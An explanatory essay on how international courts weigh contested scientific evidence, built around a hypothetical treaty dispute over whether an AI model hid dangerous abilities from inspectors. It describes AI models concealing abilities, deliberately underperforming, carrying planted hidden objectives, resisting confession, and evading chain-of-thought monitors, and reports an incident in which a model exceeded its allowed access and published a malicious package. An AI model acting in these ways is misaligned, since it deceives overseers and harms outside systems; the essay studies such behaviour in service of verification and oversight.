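# How international courts and tribunals weigh contested scientific evidence, and what this implies for disputes over the insides of AI models

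## The courts, their rules of evidence and the kind of AI dispute in question

International courts and tribunals decide legal disputes between states, some of which depend on scientific questions, such as whether a mill pollutes a river, whether a whaling programme counts as research, or whether hormone-treated beef is safe to eat. The judges are nearly always lawyers. They admit almost all the evidence that the two sides file and then decide for themselves how much weight to give each item. This practice, called free weighing, developed for ordinary documents and witnesses, but states have since used fisheries models and toxicology as evidence too.

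An international court could one day have to weigh evidence from inside an AI model. Suppose that a group of states concludes a treaty under which no party may allow the deployment of a model that conceals dangerous abilities from inspectors. State A gains access to a model that a company in State B has deployed. A's analysts train a probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers a model computes internally as its input, and report that the model gave inspectors false answers about its abilities. B's experts reply that the probe has detected something else. The model's own answers cannot settle the dispute, because A alleges that they are misleading. A sues B, and the judges have to decide which side's experts to believe.

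### No treaty yet creates such a case

No treaty known to be in force in December 2026 would put this case before a tribunal. The nearest candidate is the framework convention on AI and human rights, which the Council of Europe (2024), a European human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in September 2024. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study from a Berlin think tank, describes it as the first binding international AI treaty. But it will not take effect until five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the European Union's ratification on 15 May 2026. On 23 October, the Dutch government's treaty database, in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the EU as the only one of 21 signatories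 to have ratified. The convention enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four more signatories had ratified it the next day, it would not have entered into force until February 2027.

The convention would do little for State A even if it entered into force. It has no ban on models that conceal abilities and no international inspectors; each party sets up its own oversight bodies. It does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet available for use, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Under Article 29, two parties that disagree about what the convention means must negotiate or use "any other peaceful means of their choice". They could agree to go to court, but neither could force the other to.

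*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) urges international legal efforts to regulate AI. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on verifiable prohibitions with robust enforcement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, aims to stop the development of superintelligent AI and includes an article on resolving disputes, but it was written privately and no state has adopted it. Verification is an obstacle for all such plans. According to an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, no credible mechanism exists for checking claims about what a model can do, which makes treaties hard to sustain. Evidence from inside the model might help provide such a check, so its treatment in court deserves attention before a treaty exists.

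### Three kinds of tribunal

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague is the main judicial organ of the United Nations. Under its Statute, the General Assembly and the Security Council, voting separately, elect fifteen judges for nine-year terms, no two of the same nationality. Candidates must be qualified for the highest judicial office in their own country or be recognised authorities on international law. They do not need scientific training. A state that is party to a case and has no judge of its nationality on the bench may choose one for that case, who votes on equal terms with the others.

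Only states may be parties before the ICJ, which excludes both the company that built the model and the European Union, the only body to have ratified the Council of Europe convention. Two states can agree to submit an existing dispute, or they may already belong to a treaty that sends disputes to the Court. States may also declare in advance that they accept the Court's jurisdiction over any question of international law, in relation to other states that have done the same. Such declarations could allow a claim under general international law without any AI treaty, for instance a claim that a state let a model on its territory attack another state's networks. But neither the United States nor China, where companies build most of the leading models, has a declaration in force. According to a statement published by the Court, it is a court of both first and last instance. No higher court can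 correct its mistakes about science, and it will reopen a judgment only if a decisive new fact comes to light.

A panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) hears complaints that a member has broken one of the organisation's trade agreements. The respondent cannot block a panel, because WTO members set one up unless all of them, including the complainant, agree not to. The two governments try to agree on the panellists, normally three, from names proposed by WTO staff. If they fail, the Director-General appoints the panellists at either side's request. Marceau and Hawkins (2012), in *Experts in WTO Dispute Settlement*, describe panellists as experts in trade law and policy who may need outside help with technical matters. By their count, members had started 438 disputes by May 2012, and panels had sat in 206. Panels called on scientific experts in at least 13 disputes and asked other international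 organisations for input in at least 19 more. An Appellate Body reviewed panels' legal findings until it lost its quorum in December 2019. An AI case could reach a panel if one member banned another's models and the exporting state complained, although it is unsettled which WTO agreements would apply to a model.

An inter-state arbitral tribunal exists for a single dispute. The states choose its members and pay for it, and they either agree on its procedure or leave that to the arbitrators. They may consent to arbitration after a dispute arises or years earlier in a treaty. The best-known example of advance consent is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under its Annex VII, each side names one arbitrator, the two sides name three more together, and an outside official fills any seat on which they cannot agree. Annex VIII provides for a rarer kind of tribunal, made up of specialists in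 fields such as fisheries or marine research. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, founded in The Hague in 1899, has no permanent bench, but it supplies many of these tribunals with staff, hearing rooms and model rules.

### The texts that create free weighing

Cohen (2023) points out in *Documentary Evidence* that the International Court of Justice (ICJ) has the most extensive rules on documents of any court that hears disputes between states. These rules are still short, with the main provisions in five articles of the Court's Statute and further procedural detail in its *Rules of Court* (1978).

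| Article of the Statute | Power of the Court | Matching Rules of Court |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | Make all arrangements for taking evidence | Rule 58: the Court settles how to handle evidence and examine experts, after hearing the parties' views |
| 49 | Ask a party for any document or explanation, and formally note a refusal | Rule 62: the Court may do so at any time and may seek information itself |
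| 50 | Entrust any person or body with an enquiry or an expert opinion | Rule 67: the Court defines the task, and the parties may comment on the result |
| 51 | Set the conditions for questioning witnesses and experts | Rules 63 to 65: the parties call experts, who make a solemn declaration and take questions from counsel and judges |
| 52 | Refuse evidence that arrives after the deadline, unless the other side consents | Rule 56: a late document needs the other side's consent or the Court's permission |

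These provisions don't set a test of reliability, rank one kind of evidence above another, or bind judges to the opinion of an expert, even one they appointed. Devaney (2021), in *Reappraising The Role of Experts in Recent Cases*, calls the provisions on experts "rudimentary" and blames them for confusion about the expert's role. The provisions do leave room for experiment, and the ICJ has made most of its changes of practice over the past fifteen years without any change to the Statute.

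The Court stated this principle in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). Nicaragua accused the United States of arming rebels and mining its harbours, and the United States withdrew from the proceedings before the Court reached the merits. When a party is absent, Article 53 of the Statute requires the Court to satisfy itself that the other side's claims are well founded in fact and law. Because the United States was absent and much of the evidence consisted of newspaper reports and politicians' statements, the judges had to explain how they would weigh it. They held that the Court has "freedom in estimating the value of the various elements of evidence", within the limits of the Statute and Rules and subject to general principles of judicial procedure. Press reports could not prove a fact on their own but could help to corroborate one. The judges gave little weight to a minister's statement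 when it helped his own government and a good deal more when it hurt it.

Under Article 11 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, which governs WTO disputes, a panel should make "an objective assessment of the matter before it", including the facts. The Appellate Body inferred from this that the credibility and weight of evidence are, in principle, for the panel to judge, so long as it does not deliberately disregard or distort what the parties submit. Article 13 allows panels to seek information from any relevant source, consult individual experts, or request a written report from an expert review group on a scientific point that a party has raised. Marceau and Hawkins explain that the Appellate Body regards this power as indispensable to the duty in Article 11, since a panel can hardly assess science objectively without understanding it.

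The Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement) also covers disputes about food safety and animal and plant health. Under the general rules a panel "may" consult experts, but under Article 11.2 of the SPS Agreement a panel facing scientific or technical issues "should seek advice from experts chosen by the panel in consultation with the parties". This stronger wording helps to explain why most of the WTO's experience with scientists comes from disputes over beef, apples and salmon. Article 11.2 would not directly help in a dispute over AI, because a restriction on a model is not a sanitary measure.

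Arbitrators usually have explicit freedom to assess evidence. Under the 2012 rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which parties can adopt for their case, the tribunal decides whether evidence is admissible, relevant and material, and how much weight to give it.

There are few real limits on the evidence parties can submit, and the most common is lateness. After the written phase at the ICJ has closed, a state can add a document only if the other side consents or the Court is persuaded that the document is necessary. Counsel may still refer to a readily available publication, which matters in a fast-moving science because an important paper may come out a month before the hearing. WTO panels set their own deadlines for each case.

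The other clear exclusion is for settlement talks. The ICJ's predecessor held in the *Chorzów Factory* case (1927) that it could not take account of admissions or proposals made in negotiations that had failed to produce an agreement. Without this rule, no state could safely make an offer. The rule protects the bargaining, but not every fact that comes up during it. In *Korea–Alcoholic Beverages* (1998), a WTO panel allowed parties to use information they had learned in the confidential consultations that precede a case.

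Unlawful collection has not barred evidence in the same way. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), British warships had swept Albanian waters for mines without permission, partly to secure evidence. The ICJ declared that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty but did not exclude the evidence.

### Keeping evidence out and giving it little weight

Free weighing and exclusion can both leave a piece of bad evidence counting for nothing, but they differ in when that happens and in how they treat evidence that is weak but not worthless.

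Under an admissibility rule, a court decides early, usually before considering the merits, whether an item of evidence meets a threshold, and excludes it if it doesn't. US federal judges, for example, apply the *Daubert* test to screen expert testimony for reliability before a jury hears it. Probative value is how strongly an item supports or undermines a disputed fact. Under free weighing, judges assess this at the end, in light of all the other evidence.

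A court that excludes weak evidence item by item can lose findings that would be stronger together. Suppose a probe result is three times as likely if a model is concealing an ability as it would be if the model were not. That is weak evidence, and a strict court might exclude it. Now suppose a second, independent finding also favours concealment by three to one. Together they favour it by 3 × 3, or nine to one. A court that excludes each for being weak stays at one to one. International judges do not make such calculations, but the International Court of Justice followed the same logic in *Nicaragua* when it let press reports corroborate facts they could not prove alone.

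The arithmetic depends on the findings being independent, which is an argument for screening evidence before admitting it. If both findings come from the same flawed method, the second adds almost nothing, and a judge who does not understand the method may not notice. Screening also forces an early argument about whether a technique works at all. Under free weighing, a state may spend years on a case and learn only from the judgment that the judges gave its main scientific study no weight, perhaps with a single sentence of explanation. The usual defence of free weighing is that screening exists to protect juries, and that professional judges, who would have to look at the evidence in order to exclude it, can be trusted to discount it. That is persuasive for newspaper cuttings but less obviously so for a technique that the judges cannot evaluate without help, where much depends on who helps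 them.

### Five terms for the inside of a model

State A's case would depend on terms from interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Suppose the dangerous ability is finding security flaws in the software that runs power grids. Inspectors show the model a short program with a known flaw and ask whether anything is wrong with it. The model answers that the program is fine.

*Activations* are the numbers that the model computes on the way to that answer. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, for every word or fragment of a word. Activations change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. A judge could not interpret a complete record of the activations for the inspectors' question, and neither could an expert who had only the raw numbers.

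A *probe* uses some of those numbers to classify an answer, in this case as honest or deceptive. To build it, A's analysts collect activations from answers the model gave under instructions to be honest and from answers it gave under instructions to deceive. They then look for a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* such that the score *w·h + b*, where *h* is a list of activations, is positive for the deceptive answers and negative for the honest ones. To compute *w·h*, they multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. When they score the answer that the program is fine, the result is positive, and A presents this as a sign of concealment.

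A *feature* is a direction or pattern in the activations that analysts match to a concept a person can name. For the probe, the analysts chose a concept first and then searched for numbers to fit it. With features, software often finds recurring patterns first, and people then label each one by looking at the texts that set it off. Suppose one pattern is strong whenever the model reads code with a security hole, and also when it reads the inspectors' program. Another is strong when a text mentions audits or tests. "Security flaw" and "inspection" are the analysts' names for these patterns, and B's experts may propose others.

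A *circuit* is a subset of the model's internal connections that, according to the analysts, produces a particular behaviour. A's analysts might trace connections by which the "security flaw" pattern normally leads the model to report a problem, and others by which the "inspection" pattern blocks that report. This is a much larger claim than one based on the probe, because it describes a mechanism.

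An *intervention* tests the claim by experiment. The analysts run the same question again, force the "inspection" pattern to zero, and let the rest of the computation run. If they are right about the circuit, the model should now name the flaw. If it does, A has evidence that the pattern helps to cause the false answer, whereas the probe showed only a correlation. B can still object that forcing numbers to values they would not normally take may disturb the model in other ways. If the model still answers that the program is fine, A's account of the circuit is wrong or incomplete, whatever the probe's score.

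## Evidence from inside AI models and how far analysts agree on it

State B's experts could study the same model with the same software as State A's analysts and reach a different interpretation without making a mistake. Researchers have measured how often this happens with circuits, but they have less evidence for probes, features and single interventions.

### What each kind of evidence can support

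A probe supports the claim that the model's activations contain information separating honest answers from deceptive ones. A's analysts want to make the stronger claim that the model was lying. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn against inferring causation from such a correlation, because the probe may have picked up the subject or tone of the deceptive examples instead of the deception.

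A probe's error rate depends on the kind of answers it is tested on. Analysts can count its mistakes on answers they already know to be honest or dishonest, but the resulting rate holds only for similar answers. A's known examples come from a model instructed to lie. If B's model hides an ability without being told to, its activations may look different, and analysts would need an independent way to recognise that kind of deception before they could measure the probe's errors on it.

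Even an accurate probe can raise as many false alarms as true ones when deception is rare. Suppose a probe catches 90% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 10 of a model's 1,000 answers are deceptive, the probe flags nine of them and about ten of the 990 honest answers.

A feature supports a claim about content, namely that while the model read the inspectors' program, it computed something it also computes for code with security holes. The weak point is the name analysts give the feature. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on texts in which every doctor is male and every male character is a doctor. One unit of the network becomes active when the model chooses a masculine Spanish word for a doctor. Analysts could label that unit "doctor", which would mean that the model infers sex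 from profession, or "male", which would not. The training texts fit both labels, so only new examples can decide between them.

Features can also miss cases. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers found a feature for refusing requests in chat-formatted text, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. If A's "security flaw" feature did not activate on some program, that would be poor evidence that the model had detected no flaw. Features have no general error rate either, though audits of models with planted secrets give some idea of how often they help.

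An intervention supports a causal claim, but it may disturb the model in other ways, and its result depends on how analysts measure it. Lan and colleagues point out that the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of which components matter most. Effects also vary between inputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) calculated the exact effects of individual connections in GPT-2 small, an early language model, for one input after another. The standard deviation of a connection's effect, a measure of how widely it varies, was often close to half the average effect. With the faster approximations that analysts use on larger models, it often exceeded the average. An experiment on the inspectors' one program is therefore weak evidence of what the model does with other programs.

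A circuit supports the largest claim, but it has the same problems as interventions, because analysts find circuits by running or approximating many interventions. They also have to decide which connections to keep.

In a position paper, Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods against three scientific standards. Their ratings are judgements, not measurements, and do not cover circuits separately.

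| Method | Can evidence prove its claims wrong? | Can others reproduce them? | Do they predict new behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, the usual software for finding features | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which reach decisions through concepts that experts have labelled | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show the words a model draws on | No | No | No |
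| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family of methods meets all three standards. Probes do best on reproducibility, which would matter in court because B's experts could repeat A's test and probably get the same number. The parties would then argue about what the number means.

### One small model analysed 15,840 ways

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much a finding about a circuit depends on the analyst. The motive was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. A document based on a circuit is worth little if a second competent analyst would have written a different one. Opposing experts in court would face the same problem.

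The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Researchers have studied this task for years, so the methods should work best on it.

To find a circuit, analysts have to make choices such as how to switch a connection off, what text to compare against, how to measure the effect on performance, and how many connections to keep. Mahale took options for seven such choices from published work, combined them into 18,480 specifications, and fixed the analysis plan before running them. One of the seven search objectives crashed in the software library's own code, which left 15,840 specifications. No circuit passed the threshold in 8,279 of these (52.3%), and the other 7,561 each yielded one circuit.

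A fixed program then turned each circuit into a standard statement like one a company might file. The statement located the behaviour mainly in the early, middle or late layers of the model, and described the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed according to its size. All nine combinations occurred.

Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the chance that two specifications picked at random give different statements. Suppose ten analysts study a model, and five place a behaviour in the early layers, three in the late layers and two in the middle. Ten analysts form 45 pairs. The five agree with each other in 10 pairs, the three in 3 pairs and the two in 1 pair, so 14 pairs agree and 31 disagree. The flip rate is 31/45, or 69%. In general, where *n* is the number of analysts behind each statement and *N* is the total,

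*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

which here gives 1 − (20 + 6 + 2)/90, again 69%.

The "filability" criterion is simpler and uses only the share of analysts who back the most common statement. Evidence is filable at a tolerance α if that share is at least 1 − α. At a tolerance of 20%, at least eight of the ten analysts would have to back the same statement. Only five do, so the finding is not filable.

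In Mahale's experiment the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, reached under 41.1% of specifications, was that the behaviour arises in the early layers and the circuit is distributed. The next most common, reached under 28.5%, was that the behaviour arises in the late layers and the circuit is sparse. The evidence fails even at a tolerance of 20%, the loosest Mahale considered. If every analyst had to use the same performance measure, the most influential of the seven choices, the flip rate would still be 59.4%.

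The headline figure overstates the disagreement that a court would probably see, because much of the measured disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. An analyst who keeps ten connections is hardly describing the same object as one who keeps 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to about 27%, but it varied with size. At each size from 10 to 2,000 connections, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed, while at 5,000 and 10,000 connections, no pairs disagreed.

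Statements based on the circuits that the software found flipped 27% of the time, against 42% for statements based on equal numbers of randomly chosen connections, so the circuits are not noise. From 500 connections upwards, however, the random circuits agreed with each other at least as often as the software's circuits did. A random selection that large touches almost every part of so small a model, so it nearly always produces the same statement.

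The discarded specifications are another weakness. One performance measure lost 13 of its 3,960 specifications and another lost 3,083, so a single measure accounts for over half of those that survived. The experiment also covers only one task on one small model that is years out of date. Mahale registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m, a small model with a different architecture, but had not done so when the paper appeared in August 2026. Larger models have more components, and Mahale does not predict whether that would raise or lower the flip rate.

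The criterion has limits as a rule for judges. If eight of ten analysts say "early" and two say "late", the finding passes at a 20% tolerance, even though 16 of the 45 pairs of analysts (36%) disagree. The criterion also measures agreement rather than truth, so a finding would pass easily if all the analysts used the same flawed method. Its advantage is that nobody has to decide which analytic choices are correct. A party only has to list the defensible choices and report how many lead to its conclusion.

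### Different circuits, perhaps the same mechanism

A defender of circuits can reply that two different sets of connections may carry out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found good evidence of this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave models a copying task in which a model given A B C D and later A B C should produce D. They varied only how common the copied words or word fragments were, and extracted 75 circuits from five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

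The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but connections found with one group of words also worked for the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same group of words also produced different circuits that did the same job. As a check, the researchers trained small models that used two separate mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference.

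In a lawsuit, this finding would mean that B could not discredit A's circuit merely by producing another one, and that A could claim only that its set of connections was one of several adequate descriptions, not *the* mechanism.

Mahale checked whether the GPT-2 circuits succeeded on the same sentences. Any two circuits were both right or both wrong about 60% of the time, barely more than expected by chance given their separate success rates. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

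That is convincing for the smallest circuits, which got only about half of the sentences right and so explain little, but less convincing for the largest. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of sentences even if their errors are unrelated (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905), and kappa will still be near zero. Also, Makou and colleagues kept one search method and changed the words, whereas Mahale changed the method. One method may well keep finding versions of the same mechanism while different methods do not.

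Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tested both kinds of change on GPT-2 small and two versions of a newer one-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.2. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. When they redrew the example sentences at random from the same pool 100 times, the average overlap was 0.56. Two circuits of 100 connections each have that overlap if they share 72, because 128 different connections then appear in at least one of them. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 0.80. The circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, which is discouraging for using these methods on the far larger models that a treaty would cover.

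Changing the method's settings had a greater effect. On a task that asks for a later year than the one in the prompt, one combination of settings gave a circuit whose overlap with the most typical circuit was only 0.09. Yet the two circuits matched the full model about equally well, each giving a different answer from it on roughly a fifth of inputs. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that analysts call a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 random redraws.

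More data would not necessarily help. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs was 1. The network was small enough for them to examine every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each circuit's activations fitted an average of 535.8 interpretations in terms of logical steps. Together these give more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another, and researchers cannot choose between them using the usual criteria.

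The researchers acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should have to show that it does. They also ask whether the problem matters, since an explanation that correctly predicts what a model will do, and how to change it, may be good enough without being the only one. For State A, the answer would depend on what the treaty requires it to prove. A may not need to identify the exact mechanism to show that the model recognised the flaw and gave a false answer anyway, but it probably would need to if it had to show that the company's training created a particular mechanism for deceiving inspectors.

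Peer review does not remove these disagreements. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind the same behaviour. A later study found that both were partly right and that their methods differed too much for their results to be compared.

### Audits with a known answer

One reason to use internals anyway is that two models can give identical answers for different reasons, as Lee and colleagues stress, and only their internal workings show the difference. One model may tell inspectors that the program is fine because it cannot find the flaw, while another may give the same answer after finding it. More questions might expose the second model, but not if it conceals its ability consistently. An intervention that made such a model name the flaw would provide causal evidence unavailable from its answers alone.

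Researchers test how well this works by planting a secret in a model and asking auditors to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which four teams, without knowing what to look for, audited a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it. Three of the teams found the objective. Their success cannot be credited entirely to examining the model's internals, since the exercise also included methods that work from text alone. In another 2025 exercise, however, auditors with only text access could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, behaviour close to what A alleges.

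AuditBench itself is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent audited each model 16 times with each tool and could make ten guesses at the end of each audit. With ordinary conversation alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, in which a second AI wrote varied openings for the audited model to complete, raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals.

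Tools that read or altered activations gave mixed results. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. In one case, when the agent could see features connected with government and regulation, it found a model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16. With two of the text-only tools, however, it found the bias in 15 of 16.

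When the researchers pushed models' activations towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults that they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. A confession produced by an intervention therefore does not prove that the model has the fault. State A is in a better position if its intervention makes the model name a security flaw, because anyone can check whether the flaw exists. It should also run the same intervention on sound programs to see whether the model reports flaws in those too.

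AuditBench does not show how often an auditor would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, which is the error rate a court would most want, because all 56 of its models had planted behaviours. Few courts would let a claimant make ten allegations and win if one was right. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, because narrow retraining leaves recognisable traces. On the other hand, the auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model that newer ones have since overtaken. The researchers saw it overlook useful tools and misread good evidence, so a stronger agent might learn more from the models' internals.

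Other recent tests give more favourable results for evidence from internals but are less like a real investigation. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of two models. Its researchers had altered each model in three ways, one of which made it promote a fictional dessert, Lunaria Mousse. Some features clearly matched the planted objectives, and the texts that activated them most strongly included "signature mousse cakes". On average, such features were between 5.2 and 21.8 times as active on prompts that brought out the objective as on neutral ones. But the researchers had planted the objectives themselves and had prompts that triggered them, whereas A's analysts would have to guess which prompts to compare.

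*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer, in ordinary words, questions about another model's activations. On one test, in which the audited model keeps a secret, the oracle was right 21% of the time, against 4% for the best competing interpretability method. This is a large improvement, but the oracle was still usually wrong. Judges may also find a fluent explanation in plain English more persuasive than a table of numbers, whether or not it is more accurate.

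### What developers and government testers rely on in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, because a configuration error gave them internet access that their instructions said they did not have. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and in July Anthropic had largely accepted that the model believed this. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

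The investigators examined Mythos 5's internals to judge what it believed. They used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into a paragraph of text, and a "template lens", which scores how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. They treated agreement between the two as meaningful evidence that a concept was present. These analyses "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state reflected.

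The investigators relied mostly on other evidence. They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the information the original model had received during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies attributed 79% of it to real systems, whereas the original model's reasoning had clearly recognised signs of the real internet at only 1% of its steps. The investigators also reran parts of the incident with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real changed what the model wrote but not what it did. When the altered evidence included an unambiguous statement that the host was live, the model did not upload the package by its original route in any rerun.

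Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about interpretability results, which are sensitive to technical details and leave more room for interpretation, and it warns that the autoencoders can produce made-up content. So even the developer, which had full access to the model when an outside state probably would not, used internals as supporting evidence when it investigated what its model believed.

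Written reasoning has serious faults too. Anthropic tested monitoring systems that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives reasons to expect this evidence to get worse. Better basic training improves models' ability to solve problems without writing out their steps, and later training can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI notes that monitors could use actions or activations instead, but it has so far relied on written reasoning as well.

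The British government's AI Security Institute reported a similar trend on 2 December 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used the institute's pre-release tests of new models to track the properties that make models possible to monitor. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and the written reasoning it uses to plan them. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits remain poorly understood. Evidence from inside models may therefore become more important before anyone knows how reliable it is.

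## Experts who speak as counsel: the Pulp Mills case

International judges have already decided cases on scientific evidence far outside their training. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the ICJ considered whether a paper pulp mill had polluted the river between the two countries. Both governments filed large amounts of data. Scientists spoke for each side as members of its legal team, so the other side could not cross-examine them. The Court criticised this practice, made its own assessment of the data and found that Argentina had not proved its case on pollution. Two judges dissented because they thought a court of lawyers could not evaluate such evidence without experts.

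### The mill and the river treaty

Botnia, a company formed in Uruguay by a Finnish firm, built the mill on the Uruguayan bank near Fray Bentos. Payne (2010), in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, describes it as one of the largest pulp mills in the world. Argentina sued in May 2006 and the mill opened in November 2007, so evidence of its actual effects emerged during the case. A Spanish company had planned a second mill nearby but never built it.

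Argentina relied on a 1975 treaty about the two countries' use of the river. The treaty requires a state planning works that may affect the river to inform a joint commission, notify the other state and negotiate if that state objects. Uruguay authorised the mill without completing these steps, and the Court held that it had broken its procedural duties. The judges could establish this from letters, permits and dates.

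The scientific dispute was about Article 41, which requires each state to prevent pollution by adopting suitable rules and enforcing them with due diligence. The treaty defines pollution as the introduction of substances or energy with harmful effects, so Argentina had to show that the mill had exceeded a legal limit or that something from the mill had done harm. Finding a chemical in the water was not enough. Argentina argued that Uruguay should have to prove the mill harmless, but the Court refused to reverse the burden of proof.

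The mill's future depended on this evidence. Argentina wanted Uruguay to dismantle the mill, but the Court considered that remedy inappropriate for breaches of procedure alone.

### Measurements that were hard to compare

A team from two Argentine universities sampled the river at ten sites on the Argentine side, the furthest about 16 km downstream of the mill. Three of the sites were in a bay and a lagoon, and Argentina's own counsel described the bay as relatively detached from the river. DINAMA, Uruguay's environment agency, sampled 16 sites on the Uruguayan side. The Uruguayan state water company, OSE, tested the river where Fray Bentos draws its drinking water. Botnia sampled four sites and the waste water leaving its mill.

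DINAMA began measuring the water in March 2006, 20 months before the mill opened. The Argentine team began the month it opened and obtained many of its results only from October 2008. Argentina used Uruguay's measurements to describe the water before the mill opened, although it also complained that they were inadequate and incomplete.

The *Declaration of Judge Yusuf* says that the two sides' river flow figures were very difficult to compare because they were taken at different places, depths and dates. The water samples had similar problems, and the teams had also used different sampling techniques. If one team found more of a chemical than the other, the mill might be the cause, but so might the difference in sampling depth.

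The two sides also modelled the river's flow differently. Argentina used sonar to record the water's speed at different depths for about a year and fed the results into a three-dimensional model. Botnia's environmental assessment used a two-dimensional model, which does not distinguish between depths. The choice of model could matter because flow determines how quickly effluent disperses, and both sides accepted that the river near the mill sometimes stagnates or runs backwards.

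The Court saw no need to examine the models. It reasoned that the joint commission must have considered the river's capacity to absorb waste when it set its water-quality standards. Unless someone showed that the mill's discharges exceeded those standards, the judges could not find a violation, whichever model was better. This shortcut is sensible for pollutants covered by the commission's standards, but those standards did not cover phosphorus, one of the main pollutants in dispute.

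A third set of data came from the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies. The IFC had helped to finance the mill, and it hired a consultancy, EcoMetrix, to study the mill's likely effects before it opened and to monitor it afterwards.

### Scientists on the legal teams

Three scientists addressed the judges. Howard Wheater, a hydrologist at Imperial College London, and Juan Carlos Colombo, who ran an environmental chemistry laboratory at the National University of La Plata, spoke for Argentina. Neil McCubbin, an engineer, spoke for Uruguay. The judges later used measurements from a document they called the "Colombo Report", so at least one speaker, Colombo, was presenting a case that relied partly on work bearing his name.

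Unlike experts, counsel argue for a client, make no solemn declaration and do not face cross-examination. The judges questioned the parties during the hearings, but a party can choose who replies and may reply in writing, so this is a weak substitute for asking a chemist to defend a measurement on the spot.

Philippe Sands, one of Argentina's lawyers, had encountered this practice before, as he explains in *Water and international law* (2010). In the *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* case (1997), about dams on the Danube, Hungary and Slovakia filed more than 10,000 pages of argument, over three quarters of it scientific. The hearings took three weeks, and the Court generally sat for only three hours each morning. Letting scientists speak as counsel avoided long sessions of questioning, but Sands acknowledges that it left their expertise untested. By contrast, the Court heard witnesses over 20 days in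 *Corfu Channel*, its first case, with extensive cross-examination.

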